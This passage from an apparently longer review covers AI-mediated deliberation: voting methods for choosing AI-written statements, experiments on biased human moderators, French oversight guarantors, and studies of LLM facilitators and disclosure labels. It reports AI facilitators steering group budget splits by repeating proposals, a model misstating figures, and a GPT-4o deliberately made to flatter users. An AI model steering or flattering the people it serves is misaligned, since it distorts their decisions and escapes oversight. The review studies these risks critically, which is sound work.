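Majority choice can also disadvantage minorities. The Habermas Machine selects among its drafts with the Schulze method, which compares them in pairs. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that a slight majority can override everyone else. They imagine 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft and regards the neutral ones as interchangeable, the insulting draft wins.

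Their alternative, the proportional veto core, gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group of 30 per cent of participants can block a draft if all its members prefer more than 70 per cent of the possible drafts to it. With 100 participants, two people who prefer all 99 neutral drafts could block the insult. Organisers can apply the rule by generating many drafts and asking participants picked at random to strike out the one they like least, until one remains.

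Under the formula that Chooi and colleagues give, getting within 10 percentage points of the full guarantee with 95 per cent confidence takes about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many vetoes. No assembly will do that by hand. A model could predict the vetoes, but the protection would then depend on how accurate its predictions are.

The larger problem for preventing steering is that the veto's strength depends on which drafts the AI tends to produce. In the budget assembly, the 21 opponents of library closures are 42 per cent of the members, so they could block a closure plan only if they preferred more than 58 per cent of the drafts to it. If the model rarely writes a draft that keeps the libraries open, they can't block the plan. Chooi and colleagues recognise that participants must find the mix of drafts acceptable. In one option they use, the model writes each draft from the viewpoint of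 a randomly drawn participant. The opponents could then at least block the harshest closure plans, since they would prefer both their own drafts and the moderates' drafts to those plans. In tests on preferences that ChatGPT invented for fictional people, the Schulze method sometimes chose drafts that sizeable groups should have been able to block. Drafts that a model wrote directly as common ground did well, except when the model was poorly matched to the population.

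### What a set of statements owes a minority

An assembly can publish several group statements that disagree, which raises the question of whose views get a statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines voting theory with language models to choose a short list, or slate, of statements. The method uses a model to answer two kinds of query. A discriminative query, DISC(i, α), predicts uᵢ(α), the rating person *i* would give statement α. A generative query, GEN(S, r), writes the statement whose r-th highest rating within a group S is as high as possible. GEN(S, 20), for example, looks for the statement that maximizes the lowest rating among the 20 members of S who rate it highest.

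They then define a fairness condition, balanced justified representation. Suppose there are n people and k statements. The condition requires a way of matching each person i to one statement ω(i) on the slate, with about n/k people to each, so that no group S, statement α and rating θ exist for which all three of these hold:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

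The condition is violated if all members of a group large enough to deserve a statement rate the same statement α above the one they got. This matters for steering because α can be anything that someone could write, even if the AI never wrote it. The condition therefore covers omissions that quote grounding misses.

Take 100 residents and five statements, so that 20 people deserve one. Twenty residents want every library kept open and would pay more tax for it, and each of them would rate a statement to that effect 6 on a scale from 0 to 6. If all five statements on the slate favour closures and none of the 20 rates any of them above 2, the slate violates the condition. Fish and colleagues avoid this with a greedy procedure:

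1. Ask for the statement that best suits some 20 of the people who remain.
2. Add it to the slate and remove the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat until there are five statements and nobody is left.

The procedure can't ignore the library group. All 20 members are still present at the start of the first round that removes any of them, so a statement exists that 20 people rate at 6, and the query must return one at least as good. Everyone removed in that round therefore gets a statement that they rate at 6.

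The condition guarantees only that at least one of the 20 library supporters is satisfied. If one of them leaves early because another statement suits them perfectly, the other 19 are too few to be guaranteed anything. Smaller groups have no guarantee either. In Zaghouani's example of 200 people discussing transport, the 12 who care mainly about disabled access would be guaranteed a statement only if the slate had at least 17. Larger groups are guaranteed more. With five statements, the 21 opponents of closures in the 50-member budget assembly would be guaranteed two, because the condition lets at most nine of them go unsatisfied and each statement represents ten people.

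Fish and colleagues also prove that no procedure can guarantee the condition in every case if the model can read only a few people's opinions at a time when it writes. For 50 people and five statements, eight opinions at a time is too few, and tables in the budget assembly have seven or eight members. A view that a few people hold at each table can disappear from every table's summary. The proof uses contrived preferences. Fish and colleagues show that random samples are enough when opinions have some structure, but the samples their theorem requires are far larger than a table.

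### What happened when people rated the results

In a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues tested the method on American views of abortion. In August 2024 they surveyed 100 US residents and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the answers into five statements. They then asked 100 other residents to rate the statements and matched 20 people to each one. Of this second group, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels.

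Fish and colleagues also gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked it for five statements, without the rest of their method. With this simple version, 78 people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings. The mean rating was 5.31 out of 6 for the original slate and 5.15 for the simple one. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025), which compares the method with the Habermas Machine, points out that participants liked the simple version about as much. Fish and colleagues also tested the fairness condition. The largest dissatisfied group they found was 5 people for their slate and 9 for the simple one, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. But they looked only for groups that preferred a statement on the other slate, so a view that GPT-4o left off both would not have shown up.

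The model was fairly good at predicting ratings. In 500 predictions it was off by 0.93 points on average, and when two ratings differed it put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time. It was worse at finding groups of like-minded people, so Fish and colleagues used a clustering program for that.

### When the model answers wrongly

The original guarantee assumes perfect answers to both queries. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, work out how much of it holds when the answers are wrong. They allow four kinds of error. Predicted ratings may be off by up to β points. A statement the model writes may have only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would have, their ratings may be δ points lower, and the model may consider only statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length.

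With these errors, a more thorough version of the procedure still protects any group that is 1/(γμ) times the usual size, to within 2β + δ rating points. If β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, a group in the example with 100 residents now needs 28 people instead of 20, so 27 people could lose their statement altogether without violating the guarantee. Even if all 28 would rate a missing statement 6, the guarantee is violated only if each of them got a statement they rate below 3. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller loss in ratings. Their faster version, which works when the model makes no errors in rating or length, has no guarantee when it does.

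The theorem helps guard against steering because it holds no matter why the model's answers are wrong. It covers a model that underrates one side's support by up to β points as well as one that makes random mistakes of that size. But organisers would need to know β, the largest error, which they can't work out from an average of 0.93. They could estimate it by asking members to rate a few statements and comparing their ratings with the model's predictions, separately for each camp.

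Boehmer and colleagues also built a working version, PROSE, which needs only people's written comments and a word limit for the slate. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table compares it with GPT-4o given the same comments and a single instruction. A violation is a sampled alternative statement that a large enough group would have preferred.

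| Data | Mean rating (1–6), PROSE | Mean rating, single instruction | Violations, PROSE | Violations, single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, balanced | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control reviews, mostly extreme | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

PROSE was clearly better, but it did not meet the exact condition on any of the four. All the ratings came from GPT-4o under a different prompt, with no human raters, and the alternatives were all statements that PROSE had generated along the way. If GPT-4o never writes a certain view, or misjudges its supporters both within PROSE and as the rater, this test can't detect the failure. Boehmer and colleagues list bias towards particular viewpoints among the risks and say that the method should at most inform decisions.

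The best safeguard against a biased model is a check that Fish and colleagues propose under the motto "trust, but verify". Participants rate each other's own statements alongside the AI's slate, and the organisers adopt the slate only if no participant's statement reveals a violation. Suppose a resident has written "keep every library open and raise the tax to pay for it". If 20 people rate it 6 and the slate gives all of them statements they rate lower, the slate fails, however the model behaved. If organisers reject the slate, a sensible fallback is to choose one from the statements that participants rated.

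The check needs real ratings, and 100 people can't each rate 100 statements with much care. It also works only if somebody has written down the missing view.

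## Human moderators: experiments on their influence and the rules that bind them

In the voting models, members' opinions are fixed, so a mediator can only exploit the opinions they already hold. In practice, whoever runs the discussion can also change those opinions, and political scientists measured this effect in human moderators years before AI was used to mediate. Organisers of deliberative polls have rules to keep moderators neutral, and France appoints outsiders to oversee its national citizens' conventions, but there is much less evidence on whether these safeguards work than on moderators' influence.

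### Scripted moderators at Yale

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, ran their experiment in a politics course at Yale in autumn 2007. The 107 students voted on two of their course requirements. For the written work, they could choose three short papers or one short paper plus a long one. For the exam, they could choose a single final on the whole course or a midterm followed by a final on the later lectures. The majority's choice bound the whole class, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

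Students in each of the course's weekly sections were randomly assigned to groups of four to six, 24 groups in all. Each group discussed the written work for 15 minutes and cast secret ballots, then did the same for the exam. Twelve graduate students moderated, and for each discussion the researchers randomly told the moderator to stay neutral or to favour one option. Moderators told to favour an option read out short statements at the start, halfway through and at the end, and could nod or shake their heads while students spoke. Those favouring the long paper, for example, said that three papers need three ideas and that finding ideas is the hardest part. The professor had already given the whole class the information behind these arguments.

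| Share voting for the less popular option | Neutral moderator | Moderator favouring it | Moderator favouring the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written work: one short and one long paper | 17% (7 of 41) | 38% (12 of 32) | 3% (1 of 34) |
| Exam: one final on the whole course | 6% (3 of 49) | 19% (5 of 27) | 0% (0 of 31) |

Of the 32 students whose moderator argued for the long paper, using three statements and some nodding, 4 had preferred it beforehand and 12 voted for it. Under neutral moderators, support fell from 8 students to 7. In the exam discussion, support for the popular midterm option fell from 94 to 74 per cent when the moderator argued for the single final, partly because two students ended up indifferent. Moderators who backed the popular option had less effect, since few students were left to win over.

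The 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-paper effect runs from almost zero to 41 points, and it is probably too narrow because the researchers treated students in the same group as independent. If the votes within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would be about 16 per cent wider and include zero. The interval for the exam effect would still narrowly exclude zero after this correction. So would the long-paper interval if the analysis adjusts for each student's prior preference, which puts the effect at 23 points. The influence is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

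The experiment comes close to a planted-bias test, and it included a procedure that might have worked as a safeguard. In some groups, also chosen at random, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak, and the moderator enforced time limits. Spada and Vreeland found no significant interaction between this rule and the moderator's lean, so there is no sign that equal turns protected participants from the moderator's influence. But with three kinds of script and two discussion rules, each combination had only about four groups, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

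The turn-taking rule itself raised support for the long paper by 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator arguing for it. It made no significant difference in the exam discussion. Spada and Vreeland think it may have protected the minority's position in the first vote. That may be good, but it also means a turn-taking rule with no reference to the issue can change a vote.

It is hard to say how well the results apply to citizens' assemblies. Students may be easier to persuade than older residents, and they may have deferred to graduate students. But they understood the choice and cared about it, which usually makes people harder to persuade, and the moderators complained that the script paralysed them. Spada and Vreeland suspect that their experiment underestimates the effect in many real settings. One of them had attended meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil,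 where moderators shouted and warned that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects. Moderators in professionally run assemblies are unlikely to be so crude, so the scripted experiment is a better guide to how they might influence participants.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from that of the argument that came with it. The distinction matters for rules, because a ban on expressing opinions would stop the endorsement but might still allow the argument.

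Earlier studies point in a similar direction. In a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) attributed more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions to who moderated each group. They recorded the moderators' own preferences only a week after the discussions, which might already have changed those preferences. Farrar and colleagues (2009) found no robust difference between the effects of active and passive moderators, but none of their moderators expressed a view.

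### A search for a common direction across polls

If something in deliberative polls pushed people towards one side of politics, opinions should move the same way in poll after poll. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) looked for this pattern in 65 survey statements on which participants had significantly changed their minds, taken from polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Trained coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed five values: liberalism, cosmopolitanism (seeing issues across national borders), sustainability, egalitarianism and collectivism.

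Gastil and colleagues then compared these ratings with the change in support. A statement whose support rose from 36 to 51 per cent scored +15. A positive correlation with liberalism would mean that liberal statements tended to gain more support than conservative ones.

The correlation with liberalism was close to zero (0.02). The correlation with cosmopolitanism was 0.21, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation. The paper also reports weak shifts towards egalitarianism (0.17) and collectivism (0.11), both with a p-value of 0.09. The collectivism figures look like a mistake, since a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements gives a p-value of about 0.19. When the researchers later analysed only the 25 statements about matters of fact, the correlations were much stronger, at 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. They chose this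 subset after seeing their first results, so the finding needs checking on new data.

The study suggests that deliberative polls have no large tilt to the left or right, though it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more. Like the figures from the South Korean poll, it can't isolate the moderators' influence. Gastil and colleagues say they were not looking for causes, and suggest that discussion itself may encourage a broader outlook.

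The lack of a pattern doesn't rule out that moderators influenced opinion either. If they favoured whatever each sponsor wanted, they might push opinion left in one poll and right in the next, and the average would be close to zero. The data also leave out every statement on which opinion barely moved, so a moderator who kept people from changing their minds would not be detected.

Spada and Vreeland also raise the possibility that moderators steer groups towards agreement, which this test would miss. Laboratory groups without moderators tend to become more extreme as they talk, while groups in deliberative polls don't. The moderators may be the reason, since many have trained in conflict resolution and may prefer agreement to polarisation. Such steering would have no fixed political direction, so researchers could detect it only by comparing groups with and without moderators.

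### What a poll's moderator may do

Organisers of deliberative polls try to leave moderators very little room. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, call the approach neutral and observational, and have built it into software that runs discussions without a human moderator. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator’s Guide*, for a project of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, sets out detailed rules for human facilitators:

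- Facilitators give only their name when they introduce themselves, and never show approval or disapproval, even with a facial expression.
- They add no information that isn't in the briefing materials.
- They don't correct false statements. They can ask what others think, point to a page of the briefing or suggest a question for the experts.
- Nobody may call for a show of hands, except to choose the group's questions for the experts if there is no other way to settle them.
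- If the group discusses only one side, the facilitator asks what the other side would say.

Most of these rules restrict ways of steering that are easy to overlook. A show of hands, for example, would let a minority see how small it is. Facilitators must also keep outside observers from intervening or revealing their views through body language.

Every scripted statement and every nod by the Yale moderators who took sides would have broken the rule against opinions. The experiment therefore shows what moderators can do by breaking the rules, but not how often they break them or whether having rules stops them.

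Facilitators can also steer without breaking any rule. They have to judge when one side needs more of a hearing, and may decide this more readily for the side they favour. The guide's prompts can also favour one side. One session discusses whether regulators should let less obese patients have gastric banding, an operation that restricts the stomach. One suggested opening question is whether "more effort" should go into nutrition and exercise programmes instead, and none puts the opposite case. If every facilitator reads out the same list, every group hears the same slant.

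The guide's rules for managing the discussion don't mention summaries. Unlike a deliberative poll, an assembly needs summaries, so it can't adopt the poll's rules unchanged.

The ban on new facts also means that a false claim can stand if no participant challenges it and the experts never hear of it. It shifts influence from the facilitator to whoever writes the briefing. In deliberative polls, an advisory group with people from competing sides usually vets the materials for balance. The French convention on the end of life relied on an information pack that members of its own governance committee produced, and a team of fact-checkers who answered participants' queries during the sessions.

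The OECD's good-practice principles for deliberative processes separate the sponsor from the organisers, much as DemocracyNext's guide does, and suggest a monitoring board in some circumstances. This does not settle who checks the organisers.

### The French guarantors

In France, that job goes to a college of guarantors. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), which advises the government and parliament, hosts the national citizens' conventions. For the convention on climate, the presidents of the three national assemblies (the two houses of parliament and the CESE) were meant to choose the guarantors. For the later convention on the end of life, the president of the CESE, which organised the convention, appointed them, Reuchamps, Reber and colleagues (2024) write in *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens’ Convention*. That convention brought together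 184 residents over nine weekends from December 2022 to April 2023.

The four guarantors of the end-of-life convention were academics and practitioners from several countries. They worked unpaid, which was supposed to make them more independent, but the body that ran the convention had chosen them, so their independence depended largely on their professional standing. Strasbourg's local convention went a little further. According to Eurométropole de Strasbourg's *Le Comité des garant·es*, the convention had six outside guarantors, and the national commission for public debate named one of them.

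The guarantors' formal powers are limited. The Convention Citoyenne sur la fin de vie's *Avis N°1* (2023), their first public opinion, explains that they advised the governance committee and could ask it to justify its decisions, but took no part in making them. They attended the sessions, answered members who raised concerns and published opinions. Their only binding power was to certify the results of votes.

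At the end of the third session, the organisers held a "vote" on a badly worded question and presented it in a confusing way. The guarantors declared that it had not been a vote, since nobody had asked them to certify it. The governance committee accepted collective responsibility and took steps to prevent a repeat. The guarantors stopped a questionable result from counting, but only after members had taken part and perhaps drawn conclusions from it.

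The Convention Citoyenne sur la fin de vie's *Rapport final du Collège des garants* (2023) warns against leaving the wording of questions and answer options to the facilitators alone at the last minute, and recommends that the governance committee keep control of the main design choices. For the final text, the organisers let members choose between a draft the facilitators had compiled from all the groups' contributions and texts written by sub-groups of members. The members chose the sub-groups' texts. In the terms of the voting models, they had a fallback that the mediator had not written, which probably protected them better than the guarantors' advice could.

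In the 2025 convention on children's daily schedules, by contrast, the facilitators wrote the report, apart from a manifesto by a group of members, and the members then discussed and amended it at length, according to the CESE's *Rapport du Collège des garantes*. Some members questioned this arrangement, but the three guarantors accepted that the short timetable made it necessary. The guarantors also reported that splitting members into thematic groups had made disagreements less visible. Members might therefore not have known that another group opposed a proposal, much as opponents of library closures in the budget assembly couldn't see each other.

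These guarantors received 93 formal referrals, mostly from members, and concluded that the organisers had followed most of their recommendations. But referrals had limits. The governance committee's decision to leave out children under three stood, even though some members contested it until the end. The guarantors stayed out of questions of substance on principle, which helped them keep everyone's trust. They asked that future guarantors start as soon as the government commissions a convention, so that they can observe early choices such as how organisers select members.

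Guarantors can notice a muddled vote in front of the whole convention much more easily than a facilitator who nods at one side's arguments. At least two guarantors attended each session of the end-of-life convention. If its 184 members sat at tables of ten, two guarantors would have had about 18 tables to follow. Recordings would help, but someone would still have to compare the tables.

### How much is known about oversight

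The French record shows that guarantors can fulfil their role and that members will use them. It doesn't show how much steering they prevented, since there was no comparison with a similar convention without guarantors. Much of the evidence comes from the guarantors' own reports, and they had reason to think well of the role, though they criticised the organisers freely.

Neither of the two studies of attitude change described above varied oversight. Spada and Vreeland say they did not design their experiment to test ways of controlling moderators, but they recommend several. Organisers could warn participants that a moderator may influence them, because research on persuasion finds that warnings can increase resistance. They could also ask moderators about their own preferences beforehand, pair moderators who disagree, or assign moderators to groups at random so that their biases may offset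 each other. Random assignment cannot offset biases if the same AI system serves every table.

Researchers could easily turn the Yale design into a full planted-bias test of oversight by giving a random half of the groups an observer with the power to interrupt.

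## Experiments that measured steering by AI facilitators, and the effect of disclosure

The Yale researchers told human moderators which side to favour and counted the votes that changed. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, a paper by five Google DeepMind researchers, tested whether AI facilitators given no side to favour would still change groups' decisions. The 5.5-point cut in a charity's share comes from this paper. That result is the most direct evidence so far that an AI facilitator can steer a group without anyone intending it, but it is also the least secure part of the paper.

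### Dividing a charity budget

In November 2025, 879 online participants (846 people, some of whom took part twice) joined groups of three for three five-minute text chats. In each chat, the group discussed how to split a budget between three charities drawn at random from a pool of nine. Each member privately chose a split before and after the chat. The researchers then gave away $7,200 according to the final splits, giving groups more say over the money if their members agreed.

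The first study, with 204 participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all given the same one-sentence instruction to help the group move towards an exact split. The second study, with 675 participants, used only Gemini and compared two facilitators with no facilitator. One summarised what people had said and was instructed not to suggest allocations. The other watched for six common problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and was instructed not to lead, persuade or introduce ideas. Each group tried all three conditions in random order.

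| Second study, average per chat | No facilitator | Summariser | Problem-spotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement score (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Words written by the three participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Rating of "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
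| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement or evened out participation. Agreement had little room to rise, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator already ended in full agreement. The summariser wrote more than the three participants combined, and in the first study GPT-5 mini averaged 579 words per chat, compared with 100 for all its participants together.

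The 5.5 points are a share of one chat's budget. Three charities split that budget, so the average charity gets 33 per cent, and the women's fund lost about a sixth of that. If every chat had carried equal weight, the problem-spotter would have cost the fund only roughly $40 of the $7,200. A shift of that proportion would matter more to a council dividing £6 million.

### Repeating what participants said

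The researchers read the transcripts and think the main cause was repetition. The facilitators kept restating the splits participants proposed, including unusual ones. A number repeated this way becomes an anchor, which people adjust from instead of starting with their own view.

In one chat from the first study, a participant wanted to give two animal charities 40 per cent each and an orphans' charity 20 per cent. Another had allocated 50 per cent to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans' charity, but added that they could easily change. Gemini restated both splits, and nine seconds later the first participant offered to move to 50 and 50. Gemini then proposed 50/50/0 to the group, asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans, and kept asking for confirmation until all three participants had agreed, less than 90 seconds after the figure first appeared.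 All three had preferred the animal charities from the start, so they might have agreed on this split without Gemini's help.

A facilitator that does the group's calculations can also make mistakes. In another chat, GPT-5 mini opened by proposing three ways to split the budget, and two of the three participants later picked one. It then averaged everyone's figures and asked the group to accept the result. One participant had allocated 20 per cent to a rainforest charity and 40 per cent to humanitarian aid in Sudan. GPT-5 mini swapped the two numbers in its final proposal, which moved about 7 percentage points of the group's budget from Sudan to the rainforest charity. It posted the proposal four seconds before the chat closed, so the error probably changed little.

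If repetition caused the shift, quote grounding would not have prevented it, because each restated split really was a participant's. A veto was not enough either, since the average moved even though every participant set their final split in private and could ignore the AI completely. The reward for agreement probably drew participants towards any figure the whole group had just read, and an assembly's 75 per cent threshold may have a similar effect.

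### How far to trust the steering result

The researchers designed the experiment to measure agreement, and they describe the analysis of steering as exploratory. That analysis made 18 comparisons (nine charities for each of two facilitators), so about one should pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. The shifts for the women's fund had p-values below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests.

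The bigger problem is that members of a group end up with similar splits. Each charity came up in about 75 chats per condition, with about 225 participants in total. If every trio had fully agreed and the test treated its members as independent, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of about 1.7, and a reported p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.06. Not all groups fully agreed, so the correct p-value is probably lower.

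The researchers also compared people's splits after discussion without subtracting their splits from before it. By chance, the people who discussed the women's fund without a facilitator may have been its strongest supporters from the start. That would make both facilitators look as if they had cut the fund's share, so the matching direction of the two shifts is less reassuring than it seems.

The evidence for the repetition theory is weaker still. The researchers point out that the facilitators shifted allocations most for charities on which opinions varied most, as one would expect if the AI were repeating extreme proposals. But chance differences between conditions are also largest where opinions vary most, so the same pattern would appear if the facilitators had no effect. A better test would let the AI restate participants' figures in a random half of the chats and forbid this in the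 rest.

The researchers report that Gemini raised the share for an animal welfare charity in the first study "relative to the all-human baseline", but every group in that study had a facilitator. The baseline can only be the human-only chats of the second study, which had separately recruited participants, so this comparison isn't randomised.

The cut to the women's fund is more likely real than not, but its size is uncertain. The researchers left out human facilitators because professionals rarely work on five-minute meetings and because people differ from one another more than copies of a model do. The study suggests that a neutral AI can shift a decision, but without human facilitators it can't show whether a neutral person would shift it less.

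### What participants noticed

The researchers emphasize that participants preferred having a facilitator because it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts and ratings don't support this. Participation was just as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people felt slightly less heard, if anything, when they rated each chat right afterwards. The researchers also say that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the outcome, but the survey had no questions about trust.

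Participants could not notice the steering, because each group discussed any given charity only once. Someone would have had to compare dozens of groups to see that the women's fund did worse when an AI was present. A high satisfaction score therefore can't rule out that a mediator influenced the outcome.

Approval can also fall when nothing has gone wrong. In experiments by Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (discussed below under disclosure), a bot that suggested arguments brought more arguments into the discussion, but participants rated the discussion as less representative.

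### Tasks with a right answer

Some experiments use tasks with a right answer, which makes it easier to judge whether a facilitator's influence was good. In a "hidden profile" task, each member knows different facts, and the group can find the best option only by pooling them.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI that didn't know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and argued against early agreement. Of the 46 groups without the AI, 15 (33 per cent) chose correctly, compared with 26 of the 46 (57 per cent) where it wrote to the whole group and 26 of the 46 where it messaged members privately.

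This beneficial effect is much larger than the one in the charity experiment. However, Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the AI getting people to agree, whether or not they agreed on the best candidate. Where the AI addressed the whole group, members shared more of the private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average instead of 1.7), so better information probably explains part of the improvement. The private version did not significantly increase sharing but had the same success rate.

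*Bringing Everyone to the Table* compared an AI facilitator with a human one, which the charity study did not. Its 1,475 participants, in 281 groups, had to pick the best city for a sporting event under one of four conditions: no facilitation, a single message urging them to share information, a human facilitator or GPT-4o. The AI got groups to share more information, but neither the human nor the AI significantly changed the final decision. The two experiments used different tasks and models, and Córdova and colleagues' AI was more selective about when it intervened, which may explain why only theirs affected the outcome.

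An assembly rarely has a right answer to check against. If facilitation moves support for closing libraries by ten points, members might have pooled what they knew, or they might all have heard the same remark from the AI. The vote would look the same either way. A planted-bias test could tell these causes apart, but none of these researchers ran one.

A small bias may also grow when the same AI passes views from one person to another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, modelled a social network in which an AI alters the opinions that users express and read. In simulations on real network data, the network amplified the AI's bias, and collective opinion moved in the direction of that bias. An assembly is much smaller and lasts only days, but an AI that summarises every table overnight passes views between members in much the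 same way.

### A facilitator with a written rulebook

*Learning to GUIDE the Group*, the October 2026 study that produced the readable rulebook, also recorded whether participants' opinions changed. Its 894 participants worked in groups of three on three tasks, including an open discussion of one of two political motions. One motion was that local police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. The other was that people who gained Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, through a 2010 expansion should have to work, study or do community service to keep it. The AI followed prompts that the researchers had written for each task with 432 participants, and the 53 rules with the other 462.

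In both halves of the study, participants moved an average of 0.15 points towards the motion on a five-point scale. This shift is small, and because every group had a facilitator, the study cannot show whether the AI, the other participants or the wording of the question caused it. With the rulebook, the AI intervened 25 per cent less often and wrote 29 per cent fewer words, but the shift was the same size. This is only weak evidence that the AI was not the cause, because both versions ran on the same model and might share its leanings, and because the researchers ran the two halves one after the other with different people. Participants may also have moved further on one of the two motions than the average shows.

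Some of the rules would guard against the kind of steering that the charity experiment suggests. Under one rule, the facilitator should invite alternatives rather than endorse the first concrete proposal as the group's goal. The researchers also say the rulebook favours questions over numerical templates, which could anchor a decision.

Other rules give the AI wide discretion. If a group seems short of facts, the facilitator should supply "neutral context". The rules for deliberative polls forbid this unless the information is in the briefing. When a group converges quickly and with enthusiasm, the facilitator shouldn't bring back options the group has rejected. Under that rule, the AI would have left the 50/50/0 split alone.

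### Telling people that an AI is present

Disclosure can mean telling participants that an AI is present, showing them its instructions, or giving those instructions and the logs to outside auditors. Most experiments have tested only the simplest of these, a label saying that something comes from an AI.

Researchers in the charity experiment told participants whenever an AI was present, so if the shifts there are real, they happened despite disclosure. Because the experiment had no condition that hid the AI, it can't show whether disclosure reduced the shifts.

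In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) varied the label on a program, ArgumentBot, that joined ten-minute text discussions among four or five people in the UK about whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the discussion with a list of arguments that the researchers had drawn from a survey of 66 experts, picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it. In the first experiment, with 1,786 participants, the bot appeared as either "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". The second, with 2,611 participants, added the labels "Alex (AI Moderator)" and "Alex (AI Participant)". Some groups in each experiment had no bot.

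| Second experiment | Different arguments voiced per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 |
| Alex | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 |

The AI label may have had no effect, or it may have cancelled most of the moderator's effect. The moderator added 2.0 arguments per group without the label and 1.2 with it, which is 40 per cent less. With roughly 110 groups in each condition, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the label's effect runs from a loss of about 1.7 arguments to a gain of about 0.1. The researchers conclude that the label made no difference, because none of the gaps between labelled and unlabelled versions was statistically significant, but the data don't quite justify that conclusion.

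Vuk and colleagues measured how many arguments people voiced and did not report whether anyone's opinion changed, so their outcome is not a measure of steering. The bot chose arguments at random from a list, so any built-in lean came from the list. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that the list leaves out fringe views. Whoever writes such a list therefore has much the same influence as whoever writes a briefing. The form of the messages matters as well. In one discussion the bot made a claim in the form of a question, asking whether the group had considered that AI is good at spotting rare symptoms humans might miss, and a participant immediately agreed.

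In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a short text that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. The texts raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so it removed at most about a sixth of the effect. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

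The experiment dates from July 2024, when people had less experience of AI. It used policies on which few people had firm views, and its readers worked alone. But the finding is precise, and it suggests that a notice saying "this assembly uses AI" will do very little against steering. There are other reasons to put up the notice, most obviously that members have a right to know.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

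A label can also describe how an AI is likely to influence people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, while others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The plainest banner disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI, and it changed nothing that the researchers measured.

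A more specific banner stated that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong, and another added that this had harmed people's relationships. Both made participants trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. But participants remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to make amends. The confidence intervals are consistent with a small reduction in influence, up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the study can't show what fraction of its influence that would be. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels could give people a false sense of protection.

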